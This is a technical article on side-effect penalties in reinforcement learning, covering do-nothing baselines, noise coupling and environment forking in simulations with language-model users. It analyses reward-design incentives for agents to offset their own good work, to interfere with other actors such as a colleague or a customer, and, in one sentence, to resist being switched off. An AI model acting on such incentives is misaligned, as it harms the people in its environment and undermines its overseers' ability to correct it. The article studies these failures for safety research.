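# Do-nothing baseline rollouts in simulated environments with language-model users and services

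## What a do-nothing comparison is

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called the agent, by letting it act and scoring the results. At each step, the agent observes the state of an environment, chooses an action using a rule called its policy, and receives a number called the reward. Training adjusts the policy to favor actions that lead to more reward. Developers do much of this training in simulation, because a simulated environment is easy to restart and the agent's mistakes there do no real harm. A rollout is one run of the simulation forward from a given state under a given policy.

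In older simulated environments, hand-written rules determined how the environment responded to the agent. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a language model can now supply those responses, the agent's choices, or both. A language-model actor is a simulated user, colleague or service whose behaviour comes from a language model. *Foundations of Proactive Agents* (2026) describes a current environment of this kind, Proactivity-Gym, in which an assistant works through seven to ten simulated days with a running clock, scheduled events, tools that keep their state, and a simulated user whose trust depends on how earlier exchanges went. In some of its cases, the assistant should do nothing because the need has already passed.

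A reward function usually covers the task and leaves out everything else. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give two small examples. An agent that must cross a room quickly will walk through a vase if the vase stands on the shortest path. An agent that must make an omelette has to break eggs. Nobody can list every possible breakage in advance, and a flat ban on irreversible changes would rule out the omelette. So they subtract a side-effect penalty from the reward at each step:

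$$r(s_t, a_t) - \beta \cdot d(s_{t+1};\, s'_{t+1})$$

Here $s_{t+1}$ is the state the agent has brought about, $s'_{t+1}$ is the baseline state, $d$ measures how far apart the two are, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that difference is penalized. A sensible $\beta$ makes the penalty for smashing the vase larger than the benefit of saving a few seconds, but smaller than the reward for breakfast.

The baseline is meant to separate what the agent did from what would have happened anyway. It usually comes from a do-nothing policy, under which the agent takes no action or the nearest thing the environment allows. Krakovna and colleagues assume a "noop" action that has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. A rollout under the do-nothing policy is a baseline rollout when it serves as the reference for judging the agent.

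### Three baselines and their faults

The simplest baseline involves no rollout at all. It is the starting state, the world as it stood when the agent began, and it works well as long as nothing moves except the agent. Krakovna and colleagues' counterexample is a conveyor-belt sushi restaurant. A dish travels along the belt and a hungry customer eats it at the end. Eating is irreversible, so a penalty against the starting state can charge the agent for somebody else's lunch, and the agent can avoid the charge by taking the dish off the belt. In their experiments the agent did exactly this under two of the three deviation measures they tried, although it could have reached its goal in the same number of steps without touching the sushi. (The third measure sat at its maximum whatever the agent did, so it gave no reason to interfere.)

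The inaction baseline removes that fault. It is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing since the start of the episode. The customer would still have eaten the sushi, so the agent isn't penalized for the meal. But the agent's good work also counts as a deviation. Suppose a vase is riding toward the end of the belt, where it will fall and break, and the agent earns its reward for lifting the vase off. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken. An intact vase therefore differs from the baseline at every later step and keeps adding to the penalty, so the agent scores best by collecting the reward and then putting the vase back on the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this offsetting. It appeared under five of the eight versions of the penalty they tested with this baseline, and some of the time under a sixth.

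The stepwise inaction baseline, credited to Turner and co-authors, is the state the environment would be in if the agent had done nothing in place of its last action only. The agent may be penalized once for lifting the vase, when it earns the reward, and putting the vase back does not cancel that penalty. With this baseline, this kind of offsetting disappeared from all eight versions.

Taken literally, though, the stepwise comparison misses delayed damage. When an agent sets a vase on the belt, nothing has broken yet, and by the time the vase falls, the baseline includes the fall. The fix is to take the state the agent's action produced and the state inaction would have produced, run both forward under the do-nothing policy, and compare the two futures. Turner and co-authors compare them at a single later moment, while Krakovna and colleagues add up the comparison over all later steps, weighting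 nearer steps more heavily.

Some faults remain even then. Victoria Krakovna's forum post *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (Vika, 2020) describes an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. Once the door is open, an open door is the default, so the agent has no reason to close it. She proposes returning to the inaction baseline and preventing harmful offsetting by giving the task reward in every state where the task remains done. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no distinct finished state, and that an agent that keeps receiving reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They also point out that doing nothing can be dangerous. A car whose driver does nothing on a highway will probably crash, and comparing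 an agent against that baseline would excuse a lot of harm. Krakovna told a commenter that the baseline is meant to describe "what happens by default", not what should happen.

There is a further limitation in this work, and it matters more for what follows. Krakovna and colleagues ran their experiments in small grid worlds, with a perfect model of what each noop would lead to. Parts of their calculation also assume a deterministic environment, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result; for one test environment that broke the assumption, they gave no stepwise results of their own. In a deterministic world the do-nothing run has exactly one ending. Lindner and colleagues write the two inaction baselines more generally:

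$$T(s_t \mid s_0, \pi_{\text{inaction}}) \quad \text{and} \quad T(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, \pi_{\text{inaction}})$$

where $T$ is a probability distribution over the states that the do-nothing policy $\pi_{\text{inaction}}$ might lead to, counted from the start or from the previous step. But the penalty formula has room for one baseline state, not a whole distribution. Somebody has to decide how to get from one to the other, and the choice is not innocent, since an expected difference and a difference under shared luck are distinct quantities.

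### The support inbox

For example, an agent might work at a simulated company, where its job is to answer tickets in a shared support inbox. A language model plays a customer who writes in and reacts to the replies. Another language model plays a colleague who works from the same inbox and may answer a ticket before the agent does. A simulated refund service issues refunds when anyone calls it, but some calls fail. Doing nothing here means that the agent leaves every ticket alone while simulated time passes.

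*CARE* (2026) uses a set-up that is now common. It tests a customer-service agent on simulated users and passes or fails each case based on the recorded trace and the final state of the business records, regardless of what the agent claims to have achieved. The simulated users also react to what has happened so far. In one case, the customer denies having received a parcel, but only if the agent has looked up the delivery and reported it, so an agent that never checks won't encounter the denial.

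The three baselines carry over easily. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent would be penalized for every ticket the colleague closed, so it would gain by keeping the colleague out of the inbox. Under the inaction baseline, a refund that nobody else would have paid counts as a deviation for the rest of the day, which gives the agent a reason to reverse it after receiving the reward. The stepwise baseline, with rollouts, compares the afternoon that follows each email with the afternoon that follows if the agent sends nothing at that point.

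Both afternoons are full of chance, which enters the company in several places:

- The customer's model draws its words at random from a range of likely ones. The same grievance can come out patient or furious, and the customer may or may not write again an hour later.
- The colleague's model decides which ticket to open first, whether to answer it, and what to promise.
- The refund service fails on some calls and not on others. If a language model plays the service too, its records can go wrong unnoticed: Liu, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *EnvSimBench*, list hallucinations, contradictions and silent drift of the state among the faults of such simulators, and warn that these corrupt the reward.
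- Timing matters. When the customer and the colleague are both writing, whichever model finishes first changes what the other one reads.
- The agent's own choices are usually random as well, though only in the run where it acts.
- The computers that run the models add variation of their own.

That last source remains even when a developer sets a model's temperature to 0, which makes it choose the most likely next word every time. In *The Replay Gap*, Gonuguntla (2026) stopped coding agents partway through repairing real software, rebuilt each agent's environment, and let the same model continue from that point at temperature 0. With one small model, 90 to 96 per cent of these continuations departed from the original run. With a larger model, compressed in a different way, about half did. None of the 359 continuations changed whether the bug got fixed, but this is only weakly reassuring because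 nearly every run failed anyway.

### Two idle mornings

Forking the company at nine o'clock means saving its full state at that moment and continuing it as separate copies, called branches. There is one urgent ticket, from a customer who has paid 40 euros twice. The agent deals with the ticket in an acting branch and does nothing in an idle branch.

In one run of the idle branch, the colleague opens the ticket at twenty past nine, apologises, and calls the refund service, which works. By noon the ticket is closed, the customer has the 40 euros back, and the account is active.

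A second run starts from the same state at nine o'clock, and the agent again does nothing. This time the colleague's model happens to pick another ticket first. The customer writes again, more sharply. The colleague gets to the customer's ticket at eleven, the refund call fails, and the colleague promises to try again later but doesn't. By noon the ticket is still open, no refund has been issued, and the customer has closed the account.

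Suppose the penalty is one point for each of those three records (ticket, refund, account) that differs from the baseline at noon. A careful agent pays the refund, closes the ticket and keeps the customer, while a careless one sends a curt refusal, leaves the ticket open and loses the account. The figures below are calculated from this invented case.

| Agent's run | Penalty against the first idle run | Penalty against the second idle run |
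|---|---|---|
| Careful | 0 | 3 |
| Careless | 3 | 0 |

If the designer draws the second morning, the careless agent looks harmless and the careful one looks destructive. Drawing many mornings does not necessarily help with this penalty, because if the two endings are equally likely, both agents average 1.5 points. Krakovna and colleagues test versions of their measures that count only losses, so that improvements are not penalised. This spares the careful agent on both mornings, but the careless agent's penalty is still 3 or 0, depending on which morning was drawn.

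The story is contrived to make the endings differ as much as possible, but endings do change from run to run when a language model plays the user. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026) tested an assistant four times on each of 50 scenarios with simulated users. With Claude 4.5 Sonnet as the assistant and GPT-5-mini as the user, Success@4 was 64 per cent and Success^4 was 22 per cent. If those labels have their usual meanings (at least one success in four runs, and success in all four), the assistant succeeded in some runs and failed in others on 42 per cent of the scenarios. Some of that variation comes from the assistant's own randomness, which an idle branch would not contain, so the figure doesn't measure how much two idle mornings would differ.

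Lindner and colleagues describe a similar problem. In a chaotic environment, where any small disturbance changes everything that follows, every action leads to a state far from the do-nothing state. A strong penalty then teaches the agent to do nothing, while a weak one allows real damage, because the penalty applies to damage and incidental changes alike. In the support inbox, incidental changes occur even when the agent takes no action.

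No published system appears to run do-nothing branches with language-model users in order to penalise an agent for side effects. The nearest is *SocioVerse2* (2026), a social simulation platform that forks a population of language-model individuals into a control branch and a treatment branch. It tests a researcher's intervention, such as a media campaign, rather than an agent's actions. *SocioVerse2* attributes the whole difference between the branches to the intervention because they share a population, a decision rule, a random seed and a history. That claim is too strong for language-model individuals. The branches replay the same recorded past, but each calls the model afresh after the fork, and those calls can differ even without an intervention. *CivWorldBench* (2026), a benchmark set in simulated worlds of cities and treasuries, is more careful. It also reruns the unedited control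 from the same checkpoint, and acknowledges that differences between branches still include chance variation. *WhatIf* (2026) and *POSIM* (2026) also restart language-model simulations from saved states to compare interventions.

Research on assistants that offer help unasked uses the same comparison. Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, define the value of an intervention relative to staying silent or to an existing system, and note that a single trajectory cannot show both outcomes. None of the 13 resources and studies they tabulate has a design that identifies the long-term value an intervention adds. In Steyvers and Mayer's *When not to help* (2025), the assistant estimates how well the user would do alone, using a cognitive model of the user rather than a language model playing the user. Evidence about the noise in do-nothing comparisons therefore has to come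 from related work on forked coding environments like Gonuguntla's, agent-based simulation (in which many simulated individuals interact), and policy-gradient training (a family of reinforcement-learning methods that subtract a reference value from the reward to steady their updates).

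## What the comparison is supposed to measure

The two idle mornings in the support inbox started from the same saved state and ended differently because chance events fell out differently. A structural causal model separates those chance events from everything else. It describes the environment as a fixed rule plus noise:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t, u_t)$$

Here $s_t$ is the state, $a_t$ is the agent's action, and $u_t$ is the noise, meaning every random draw that affects this step. The rule $f$ always returns the same next state when given the same state, action and noise. Kim, Abbasov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Look Back* that any Markov decision process can be written in this form. A Markov decision process is the standard description of an environment in reinforcement learning, in which the current state and action fix the probabilities of the next state. For the inbox, $u_t$ would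 include everything random in the company, from the customer's wording to the timing of replies.

Buffalo, Pearson and Klein (2026), in *Realizing Common Random Numbers*, explain the idea using a single event in a simulated epidemic. To determine whether one person infects another, the program computes a risk $p$ from the state of the simulation, draws a random number $U$ uniformly between 0 and 1, and records an infection if $U < p$. A vaccine lowers $p$ but does not change $U$. Suppose, with invented figures, that the risk is 0.5 without the vaccine and 0.2 with it. If $U$ is 0.1, the infection happens either way. If $U$ is 0.3, the vaccine prevents it, and if $U$ is 0.8, there is no infection either way. The vaccine's effect on this event is the difference between the two outcomes at the same $U$, so it has a clear meaning only if both scenarios use the same $U$.

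### Three quantities

Let $Y_{\text{act}}$ be an outcome recorded at the end of the acting branch, such as 1 if the colleague has answered a ticket by noon and 0 if not. Let $Y_{\text{idle}}$ be the corresponding outcome in the idle branch. A side-effect penalty could be designed to measure any of three quantities.

The expected difference is the average over many acting rollouts minus the average over many idle ones:

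$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{act}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{\text{idle}}]$$

The expected distance between paired runs takes one acting rollout and one idle rollout at a time, measures how far apart they ended, and averages those distances:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\kappa}\big[d(Y_{\text{act}}, Y_{\text{idle}})\big]$$

The subscript $\kappa$ stands for the coupling, the rule for pairing the randomness of the two runs. This quantity has no definite value unless the coupling is stated.

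The distance between distributions compares how often each outcome occurs in one branch with how often it occurs in the other. Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, propose a penalty of this kind:

$$R = \max_w \big|P(V_w \mid X) - P(V_w \mid \neg X)\big|$$

$X$ is the event that a signal switches the AI on, and $\neg X$ is the event that something blocks the signal. $V_w$ is a list of measurements taken in a possible world $w$. The suggested list has millions or even billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange, so that an AI could hardly take over the world without changing some of them. The penalty is the largest change in the probability of any such list between $X$ and $\neg X$.

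A distance between distributions can detect changes that the expected difference misses. Suppose the customer who paid twice would always get 40 euros back if the agent did nothing, but gets either nothing or 80 euros, with equal probability, if the agent intervenes. The expected difference is zero. Armstrong and Levinstein's measure, applied to the size of the refund, gives 1, its maximum, because a refund of exactly 40 euros has gone from certain to impossible.

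### A ticket the agent cannot affect

Suppose the colleague answers a ticket with probability 0.5 whatever the agent does. The agent has no effect on the ticket, so a sensible penalty should be zero. The expected difference is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, and the distance between the two distributions is also zero because they are identical.

The expected absolute difference depends on how the random draws in the two branches are coupled. With independent draws, the branches are two separate coin tosses and disagree half the time. With shared noise, they never disagree, because the same draw decides both. With opposite draws, where the idle branch uses $1-U$ wherever the acting branch uses $U$, they always disagree. The figures below are calculated from this example. The "losses only" column counts only cases where the colleague answers in the idle branch but not in the acting branch.

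| Coupling | Expected difference | Variance of the difference | Expected absolute difference | Expected penalty, losses only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Shared noise | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Opposite draws | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

The variances follow from a standard identity, which Buffalo and colleagues use to explain why simulators share random numbers:

$$\text{Var}(Y_{\text{act}} - Y_{\text{idle}}) = \text{Var}(Y_{\text{act}}) + \text{Var}(Y_{\text{idle}}) - 2\,\text{Cov}(Y_{\text{act}}, Y_{\text{idle}})$$

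Each branch has a variance of 0.25, and the covariance between them is 0, 0.25 or −0.25 depending on the coupling. The coupling therefore changes the variance of a signed difference but not its average, which stays at zero because positive and negative differences cancel. They can't cancel in a distance, which makes every difference positive before averaging. Random disagreement between the branches then raises the average penalty, and more rollouts won't remove it.

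Truncation, which keeps losses and sets gains to zero, has the same effect. The relative reachability penalty, as Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring and avoiding side effects using relative reachability*, define it, is of this type:

$$d(s; s') = \sum_x \max\big(C(s'; x) - C(s; x),\, 0\big)$$

The coverage $C(s; x)$ measures how easily the agent can get from state $s$ to state $x$. The penalty adds up the states that are harder to reach from $s$ than from the baseline state $s'$. It rises if chance leaves more states within reach in the idle branch, but does not fall if chance leaves fewer.

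The problem is worse when the agent does have an effect. Suppose it reminds the colleague about the ticket, and the chance of an answer rises from 0.5 to 0.7. With shared noise, the expected absolute difference is 0.2, which matches the change in probability. With independent draws, it is 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.5, the same as when the agent had no effect. When the idle probability is 0.5, independent draws give 0.5 for every acting probability from 0 to 1. The expected penalty is then constant, so averaging more samples gives no information about the agent. This is also why the careful and careless agents both averaged 1.5 points against the idle mornings.

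The expected paired distance is at least the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions, which is the smallest expected distance that any coupling can achieve. Using the same threshold draw in both branches achieves this minimum for a yes-or-no event, but shared noise may not achieve it for richer outcomes, such as a whole email thread.

### What the agent learns from each penalty

So far a signed difference looks safer than a distance. But consider what it does in training. Let $G$ be the total task reward, let $h(s)$ be any number computed from a state, and let the comparison take place at a fixed time $T$, with the idle branch running from the start of the episode. If the agent follows a policy $\pi$, the training objective is

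$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G - \beta\,(h(s_T) - h(s'_T))\big] = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[G - \beta\, h(s_T)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}[h(s'_T)]$$

The last term is the same for every policy, because the idle branch contains none of the agent's choices. Adding a constant to every policy's score cannot change which policy scores best. The developer could skip the idle branch, subtract $\beta h(s_T)$ directly, and end up training toward the same behaviour. No coupling changes this. (The fixed time does matter. If the comparison takes place whenever the agent finishes its task, the agent influences which idle state it faces, and the last term is no longer constant.)

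A constant cannot remove a bad incentive either. In the conveyor-belt restaurant, let $h$ be 1 if somebody eats the sushi and 0 if not. In the idle branch the customer eats it. An agent that leaves the dish alone gets a penalty of 1 − 1 = 0, while an agent that snatches it gets 0 − 1 = −1, which is a bonus for the interference that the inaction baseline was supposed to prevent. The baseline prevents this interference only because the published penalties are not linear. Truncation turns the −1 into 0, and an absolute value turns it into 1. Nonlinearity makes the coupling matter, but it also makes the baseline useful, so a designer cannot avoid the problem by choosing a linear penalty.

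With a non-linear penalty, the expectation no longer splits into a part for the agent and a constant, and doing nothing may stop being the safest choice. Suppose the colleague answers 60 per cent of tickets by default, and the draws are independent. An agent that leaves the colleague alone has an expected absolute difference of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while an agent that makes sure the colleague answers every ticket has an expected difference of 0.4. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives a formal test for this fault. The penalty creates an interference incentive if, with the task reward set to zero, any policy does better than the baseline policy. The penalty in this example therefore fails the test when the draws are independent. It passes with shared noise, because an agent that does nothing then reproduces the idle branch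 exactly and has a penalty of zero, which is the lowest possible value when the penalty is a distance.

The proof in the 2020 paper that its own method avoids interference covers only deterministic environments. The method rewards an agent for keeping possible future tasks achievable. It imagines two agents pursuing the same future goal, one starting from the state the real agent has produced and the other from the baseline state, and pays out only when both have arrived. The value of a future task is

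$$\mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N, N')}\big]$$

where $N$ and $N'$ are the numbers of steps the two agents need and $\gamma$ is a discount factor below 1. The formula treats $N$ and $N'$ as independent. In a deterministic world that makes no difference. In a random one, the payout waits for the slower of two separate runs, so even an agent that has changed nothing loses value. If each run takes one step or three with equal chances and $\gamma$ is 0.9, the value is about 0.81 with shared noise and 0.77 with independent draws (arithmetic).

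The stepwise baseline changes the training objective even when the penalty is linear, because its idle branch starts from the previous state, which the agent's earlier actions helped to produce. Policy-gradient methods often subtract a reference value when evaluating an action, and this doesn't bias the gradient as long as the value doesn't depend on that action once the state is known. A stepwise do-nothing outcome meets this condition for the action it replaces. But if a developer puts this outcome into the reward, it also counts towards earlier actions, and those actions can change the baseline.

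Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the result by adding a vase to the open-door example. If the agent leaves the door open on its way to the shop, the wind will knock the vase over. A stepwise penalty with rollouts penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. If the baseline instead runs from the start of the episode, the agent is still at home and the vase is intact, so closing the door reduces the penalty.

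### Why one run can have several verdicts

The probability of an answer in each branch does not determine whether the branches share noise. For one ticket, the colleague may answer in both branches, only when the agent acts, only when the agent is idle, or in neither. If each branch has a 0.5 chance of an answer and the first outcome has probability $x$, the four probabilities are $x$, $0.5-x$, $0.5-x$ and $x$, where $x$ can be anything from 0 to 0.5. Shared noise corresponds to $x = 0.5$, independent draws to $x = 0.25$, and opposite draws to $x = 0$. Running each branch separately, even a million times, would not distinguish these cases, because the colleague would answer about half the time in each branch in all three.

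The verdict on a single run depends heavily on $x$. If the agent acts and the colleague answers, the probability that the colleague would have answered anyway is $x/0.5$. This is 1 under shared noise, 0.5 under independent draws, and 0 under opposite draws.

Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti (2026) describe the general case in the same way in *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties*. Each possible value of the noise is a complete table that lists the next state for every combination of state and action, so $|S|$ states and $|A|$ actions give $|S|^{|S| \times |A|}$ possible tables. To find the lowest and highest answers to a what-if question, one can search over every way of assigning probabilities to the tables that matches the known behaviour of the environment. Without further assumptions, the search tends to return loose bounds or the useless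 range from 0 to 1, which is also the range for the ticket. The looseness compounds over a sequence of steps.

Researchers therefore add assumptions. A common one is counterfactual stability, which holds that an outcome would have been different only if the other action made some alternative more likely relative to what actually happened. In the ticket example, the agent's action changes no probabilities, so under this assumption the colleague would have answered anyway. *Counterfactual Explanations in Sequential Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (2021) reaches a single answer by using only Gumbel-max models, a family of noise models with this property. Lally and colleagues also assume monotonicity, under which seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the imagined alternative.

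These assumptions are reasonable, but they can be wrong. Suppose the agent's email prompts the colleague to work through the queue from the bottom instead of the top, and there is time for half the tickets. If the tickets arrived in random order, each one still has a 0.5 chance of an answer, but the colleague now answers exactly the tickets that would otherwise have gone unanswered. Opposite draws model this case correctly, and counterfactual stability gives the wrong answer for every ticket. The assumptions also don't help when two actions lead to entirely different sets of outcomes, because they then have nothing to constrain. That could easily happen with a language-model customer, whose reply to a refund notice will rarely match anything it would have written after hours of silence.

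Buffalo and colleagues note that observational data can't distinguish a preventable infection from an unavoidable one, because only one of the two outcomes happens, whereas a simulator can run both with the same noise. But the result depends on the noise model the programmer wrote, and another programmer could have mapped the random draws to outcomes differently without changing any probabilities.

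Even with a fully specified model, it may be unclear whether the agent changed the outcome if nobody saved the random draws. *Counterfactual Influence in Markov Decision Processes* (2024) explains that the alternative outcome should in theory be deterministic given the noise, but that several noise values may fit what was observed. Suppose an agent's reminder raised the chance that a colleague answers from 0.5 to 0.7, and the same draw $U$ decides the outcome with or without the reminder. An answer after the reminder shows only that $U$ was below 0.7. Given that answer, the probability that $U$ was also below 0.5, so that the colleague would have answered anyway, is 5/7, or about 71 per cent. A saved value of $U$ would show whether the reminder made the difference.

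The choice of noise model is harmless for some purposes. Kim and colleagues subtract counterfactual returns linearly and prove that any noise model consistent with the environment leaves their policy gradient correct on average, so the choice affects only the gradient's variance. But when the penalty is a distance from the baseline, the choice of noise model determines the size of the penalty.

### Single runs or distributions

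A penalty can judge the agent's effect in a single run or the average effect of its way of acting across many runs. For random environments, an appendix to the 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues recommends comparing the agent's run with one counterfactual generated from the same random seed, instead of an average over all counterfactuals. This fits the baseline's purpose, since whether the agent caused a particular customer to close an account depends on what happened in that run. An average can also hide real changes. In the reversed queue, a comparison of distributions gives zero for every ticket, although every customer's outcome has changed and half of them have lost an answer they would have received.

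Armstrong and Levinstein argue for comparing distributions of outcomes with a story about a close election. An AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who has apricots instead of biscuits and, partly for that reason, votes for Alice instead of Bob. Alice wins by that one vote. The breakfast had an enormous effect in this run, and a comparison with shared noise would attribute all of it to the AI. They think it should not count as high impact, because all sorts of minor things could have changed the result of such a close election. They ask instead which changes someone could have predicted beforehand. Apricots might as easily have led the voter to choose Bob, so serving them barely changes either candidate's probability of winning.

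The disagreement is over whether causing an outcome is enough, or whether the outcome must also have been foreseeable. For training, foreseeability seems the better standard. An agent can only learn to avoid harm it can anticipate, and penalizing it for unforeseeable harm pushes it towards doing nothing, as in the chaotic environments that Lindner and colleagues describe. For investigating a single incident, examining the single run is more useful than comparing distributions, provided that somebody can defend the noise model.

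Comparing distributions also has drawbacks in training. The result depends on which records are included. If half of a company's customers leave anyway, an agent could decide which ones leave without changing the recorded total. The developer must also estimate each distribution from many rollouts, because a single rollout gives only one outcome. With only a few rollouts per branch, an uncorrected estimate of the distance between the two distributions is usually above zero even when they are identical.

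### Sampling one baseline state

Vika's forum post on baselines proposes a way to avoid most of this work. When an inaction baseline is measured from the start of the episode, the penalty depends on how many steps have passed, but standard reinforcement learning is simplest when the penalty depends only on the current state. She suggests running the do-nothing policy once from the starting state and using one state from that rollout as the baseline. In the comments she adds a variant in which the designer picks a random number of steps $N$, runs both the agent's policy and the do-nothing policy for $N$ steps, and compares the final states. This variant needs a complete model of the environment, while the original proposal needs only a model of what happens when the agent does nothing.

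The simpler version does not match the times of the two states. Suppose that the colleague closes the ticket at eleven in every idle run. If the baseline state is sampled uniformly between nine and noon, the ticket will still be open in it two times out of three. An agent that does nothing all morning ends with a closed ticket at noon, so it has a two-in-three chance of being penalized, even though the environment is deterministic. Running both policies for the same $N$ steps fixes this mismatch.

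Neither version accounts for chance, since a single idle rollout is only one of many possible draws. This is tolerable for a linear penalty because the errors average out over many episodes. For an absolute or truncated penalty, unless the two rollouts share their noise, the average penalty is the expected distance between independent draws, which was 0.5 for a ticket the agent could not affect.

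## Forking the environment into an acting branch and an idle branch

A stepwise comparison needs two futures that begin at the same moment, so the designer has to copy an environment while it is running. In the support inbox, a fork at nine o'clock goes like this:

1. Pause the simulation between actions, when no program is halfway through a task.
2. Save everything that can affect what happens next.
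3. Restore the saved state twice, into two copies that cannot affect each other.
4. Let the agent act in one copy, which becomes the acting branch.
5. Put the do-nothing policy in the agent's place in the other copy, which becomes the idle branch.
6. Run both copies until their simulated clocks show the same time, here noon. If the penalty concerns only the agent's last action, both copies follow the do-nothing policy from then on. If it concerns everything the agent does, the agent keeps acting in its own copy.
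7. Read the same records in both copies and compute the penalty.

Pausing programs before a save matters because saving in the middle of an action can record a state that never existed. *PLANARIAN* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that waits for running commands and outside calls to finish, blocks new ones, freezes the programs, and accepts the save only if every part succeeded.

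Starting both branches from a restore is safer than letting the original run continue as the acting branch, because a disturbance caused by saving then at least affects both. They suspected that saving could shift the timing of frames in a video game, so in one experiment they tested an agent that saved after every step but could never go back. It scored higher than an agent that never saved.

Reading a branch's results can also change its state. Dong, Du and colleagues (2026) describe in *DeltaBox* a system that saves the state before running a program's tests and restores it afterwards, because the tests leave caches and temporary files behind. A designer who compares the two branches' inboxes at ten and again at noon needs the same precaution if opening a ticket marks it as read.

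### What the saved state must contain

| Part of the state | What goes wrong if the copy lacks it |
|---|---|
| Files | Running programs rely on contents that are no longer on disk. |
| Process memory | Programs restart from scratch, and the colleague's half-written reply disappears. |
| Databases | The branches start from different tickets. If they share one database, the agent's refund appears in the idle branch. |
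| Clock | A branch restored later sees a later time. Overdue events all happen at once, and the customer seems to have waited longer. |
| Pending requests and scheduled events | A refund call under way at nine disappears or goes out twice, and an email due at ten never arrives. |
| Random-generator state | Chance events can differ from the first draw onwards. (Saving it gives both branches the same starting point, but they may not stay in step.) |
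| Each actor's conversation history | The customer complains again about something the colleague has already settled. |
| Each actor's hidden instructions | The customer's model has to invent its goal and the details of the order. |
| Each actor's long-term memory | The colleague no longer knows this customer's past problems. If the branches share one memory store, the idle colleague can look up what the agent did. |

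In *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark for conversational agents, the simulated user's hidden instructions include details that the opening request leaves out, such as places, dates and names. The user reveals them only when the agent asks.

All these parts must come from the same moment. Dong and colleagues note that if a system restores only the files, a running program's memory still holds file contents that no longer exist, and if it restores only the memory, the program resumes with files that have since changed.

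A copy of the environment can miss the actors' conversation histories because they may be stored outside it. Dong and colleagues connected their system, DeltaBox, to LangGraph, a framework for building agents. DeltaBox saves the files and programs inside the sandbox, the isolated environment where an agent's commands run, but LangGraph keeps its own state on the host machine. If the customer and the colleague ran in such a framework, a perfect copy of the sandbox would contain none of their conversations. *SCLATE* (Jung, Salekin and colleagues, 2026) deals with a similar problem in a system that takes agents through simulated weeks of work. The developer declares the agent's state and its memory system's state separately, and specifies how to save and restore each. A do-nothing comparison would also need such a declaration for every actor.

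Some recovery systems deliberately keep the history. When Planarian returns to an earlier state, it leaves the agent's conversation intact and adds a note about what happened, so the agent can learn from a failed attempt. Doing this with the colleague would spoil the baseline, because the colleague would know about the agent's refund in the idle branch, where the agent did nothing.

### Three systems that fork a sandbox

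DeltaBox serves coding agents that try one repair, back out and try another. Dong and colleagues found that, on average, 12.2 per cent of the memory and about 0.005 per cent of the files change from one step to the next. DeltaBox therefore copies only the changes. To save the files, it makes the current layer of changes read-only and puts a fresh writable layer on top. To save the memory, it duplicates the running process and freezes the duplicate, which it later uses as a template for new copies.

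On recorded searches for repairs to real software, from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified, DeltaBox took 10.83 milliseconds on average to save, all while the agent was already waiting for its language model, and 1.86 milliseconds to restore. E2B and CubeSandbox, which save whole virtual machines, took 0.8 to 1.1 seconds to save and 0.4 to 0.6 seconds to restore. DeltaBox can also start up to 64 copies from one template, at 0.55 to 5.1 milliseconds each, which would suit a designer who wants many idle rollouts from the same moment.

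DeltaBox is fast partly because it keeps all the branches inside one virtual machine. The branches share the machine's kernel, its network proxy and any files outside the task's folder, none of which DeltaBox saves. If the ticket database were stored outside that folder, changes made in one branch would appear in the other.

Planarian is also designed to restore state held by outside services. It saves local files and programs directly, and sends requests to a remote database through a proxy that records how to undo them. The proxy stores the affected rows before each change and records which entries were changed afterwards. To return to an earlier state, Planarian runs the undo actions in reverse order. When Guo, Chen and colleagues replayed recorded tool calls and saved after each one, saving added 1 per cent to the completion time of nine system-administration tasks, less than 3 per cent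 for 16 software-building tasks, and 3 per cent for 50 database tasks. With 8 gigabytes in memory, an incremental save was 74 times as fast as a full one, and a fork was 4 times as fast.

Undoing changes lets one agent retrace its steps, but it doesn't provide two branches at once. If both branches wrote to one database, undoing the acting branch's changes would disturb the idle branch. Planarian therefore bars forked sandboxes from using services that can only undo changes. Full forking requires a service that can create its own branches, such as the databases Neon and Dolt. A designer could instead run the acting branch, undo it, and then run the idle one. But the prototype handles only database requests and refuses any it cannot reverse. It also assumes that nobody else is changing the records the agent can see. In the support inbox, the colleague works on the same tickets, so the colleague's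 requests would have to pass through the proxy too.

The third system, from Nvidia, copies a running container (a packaged set of programs and files) along with its internal network connections. The copies share each page of memory until one writes to it. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *TimeTravelContainer*, tested it on a chip-design program with a large circuit loaded. Making a usable copy took 1.03 seconds, compared with 86.5 seconds for saving to disk, restarting the program and loading the file. On a larger circuit, the times were 3.01 and 185.7 seconds. Just after the fork, six copies of the first circuit needed 7.5 gigabytes of memory instead of 25.1. After some editing, they needed 12.2 instead of 27.9.

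Those tests didn't use a language model, so the times don't include waiting for a model's replies. With a second chip-design program, they checked that forked and freshly started copies produced the same layouts, error reports and repair verdicts. A designer of do-nothing comparisons should run a similar check, but only on the parts of the environment that don't involve chance.

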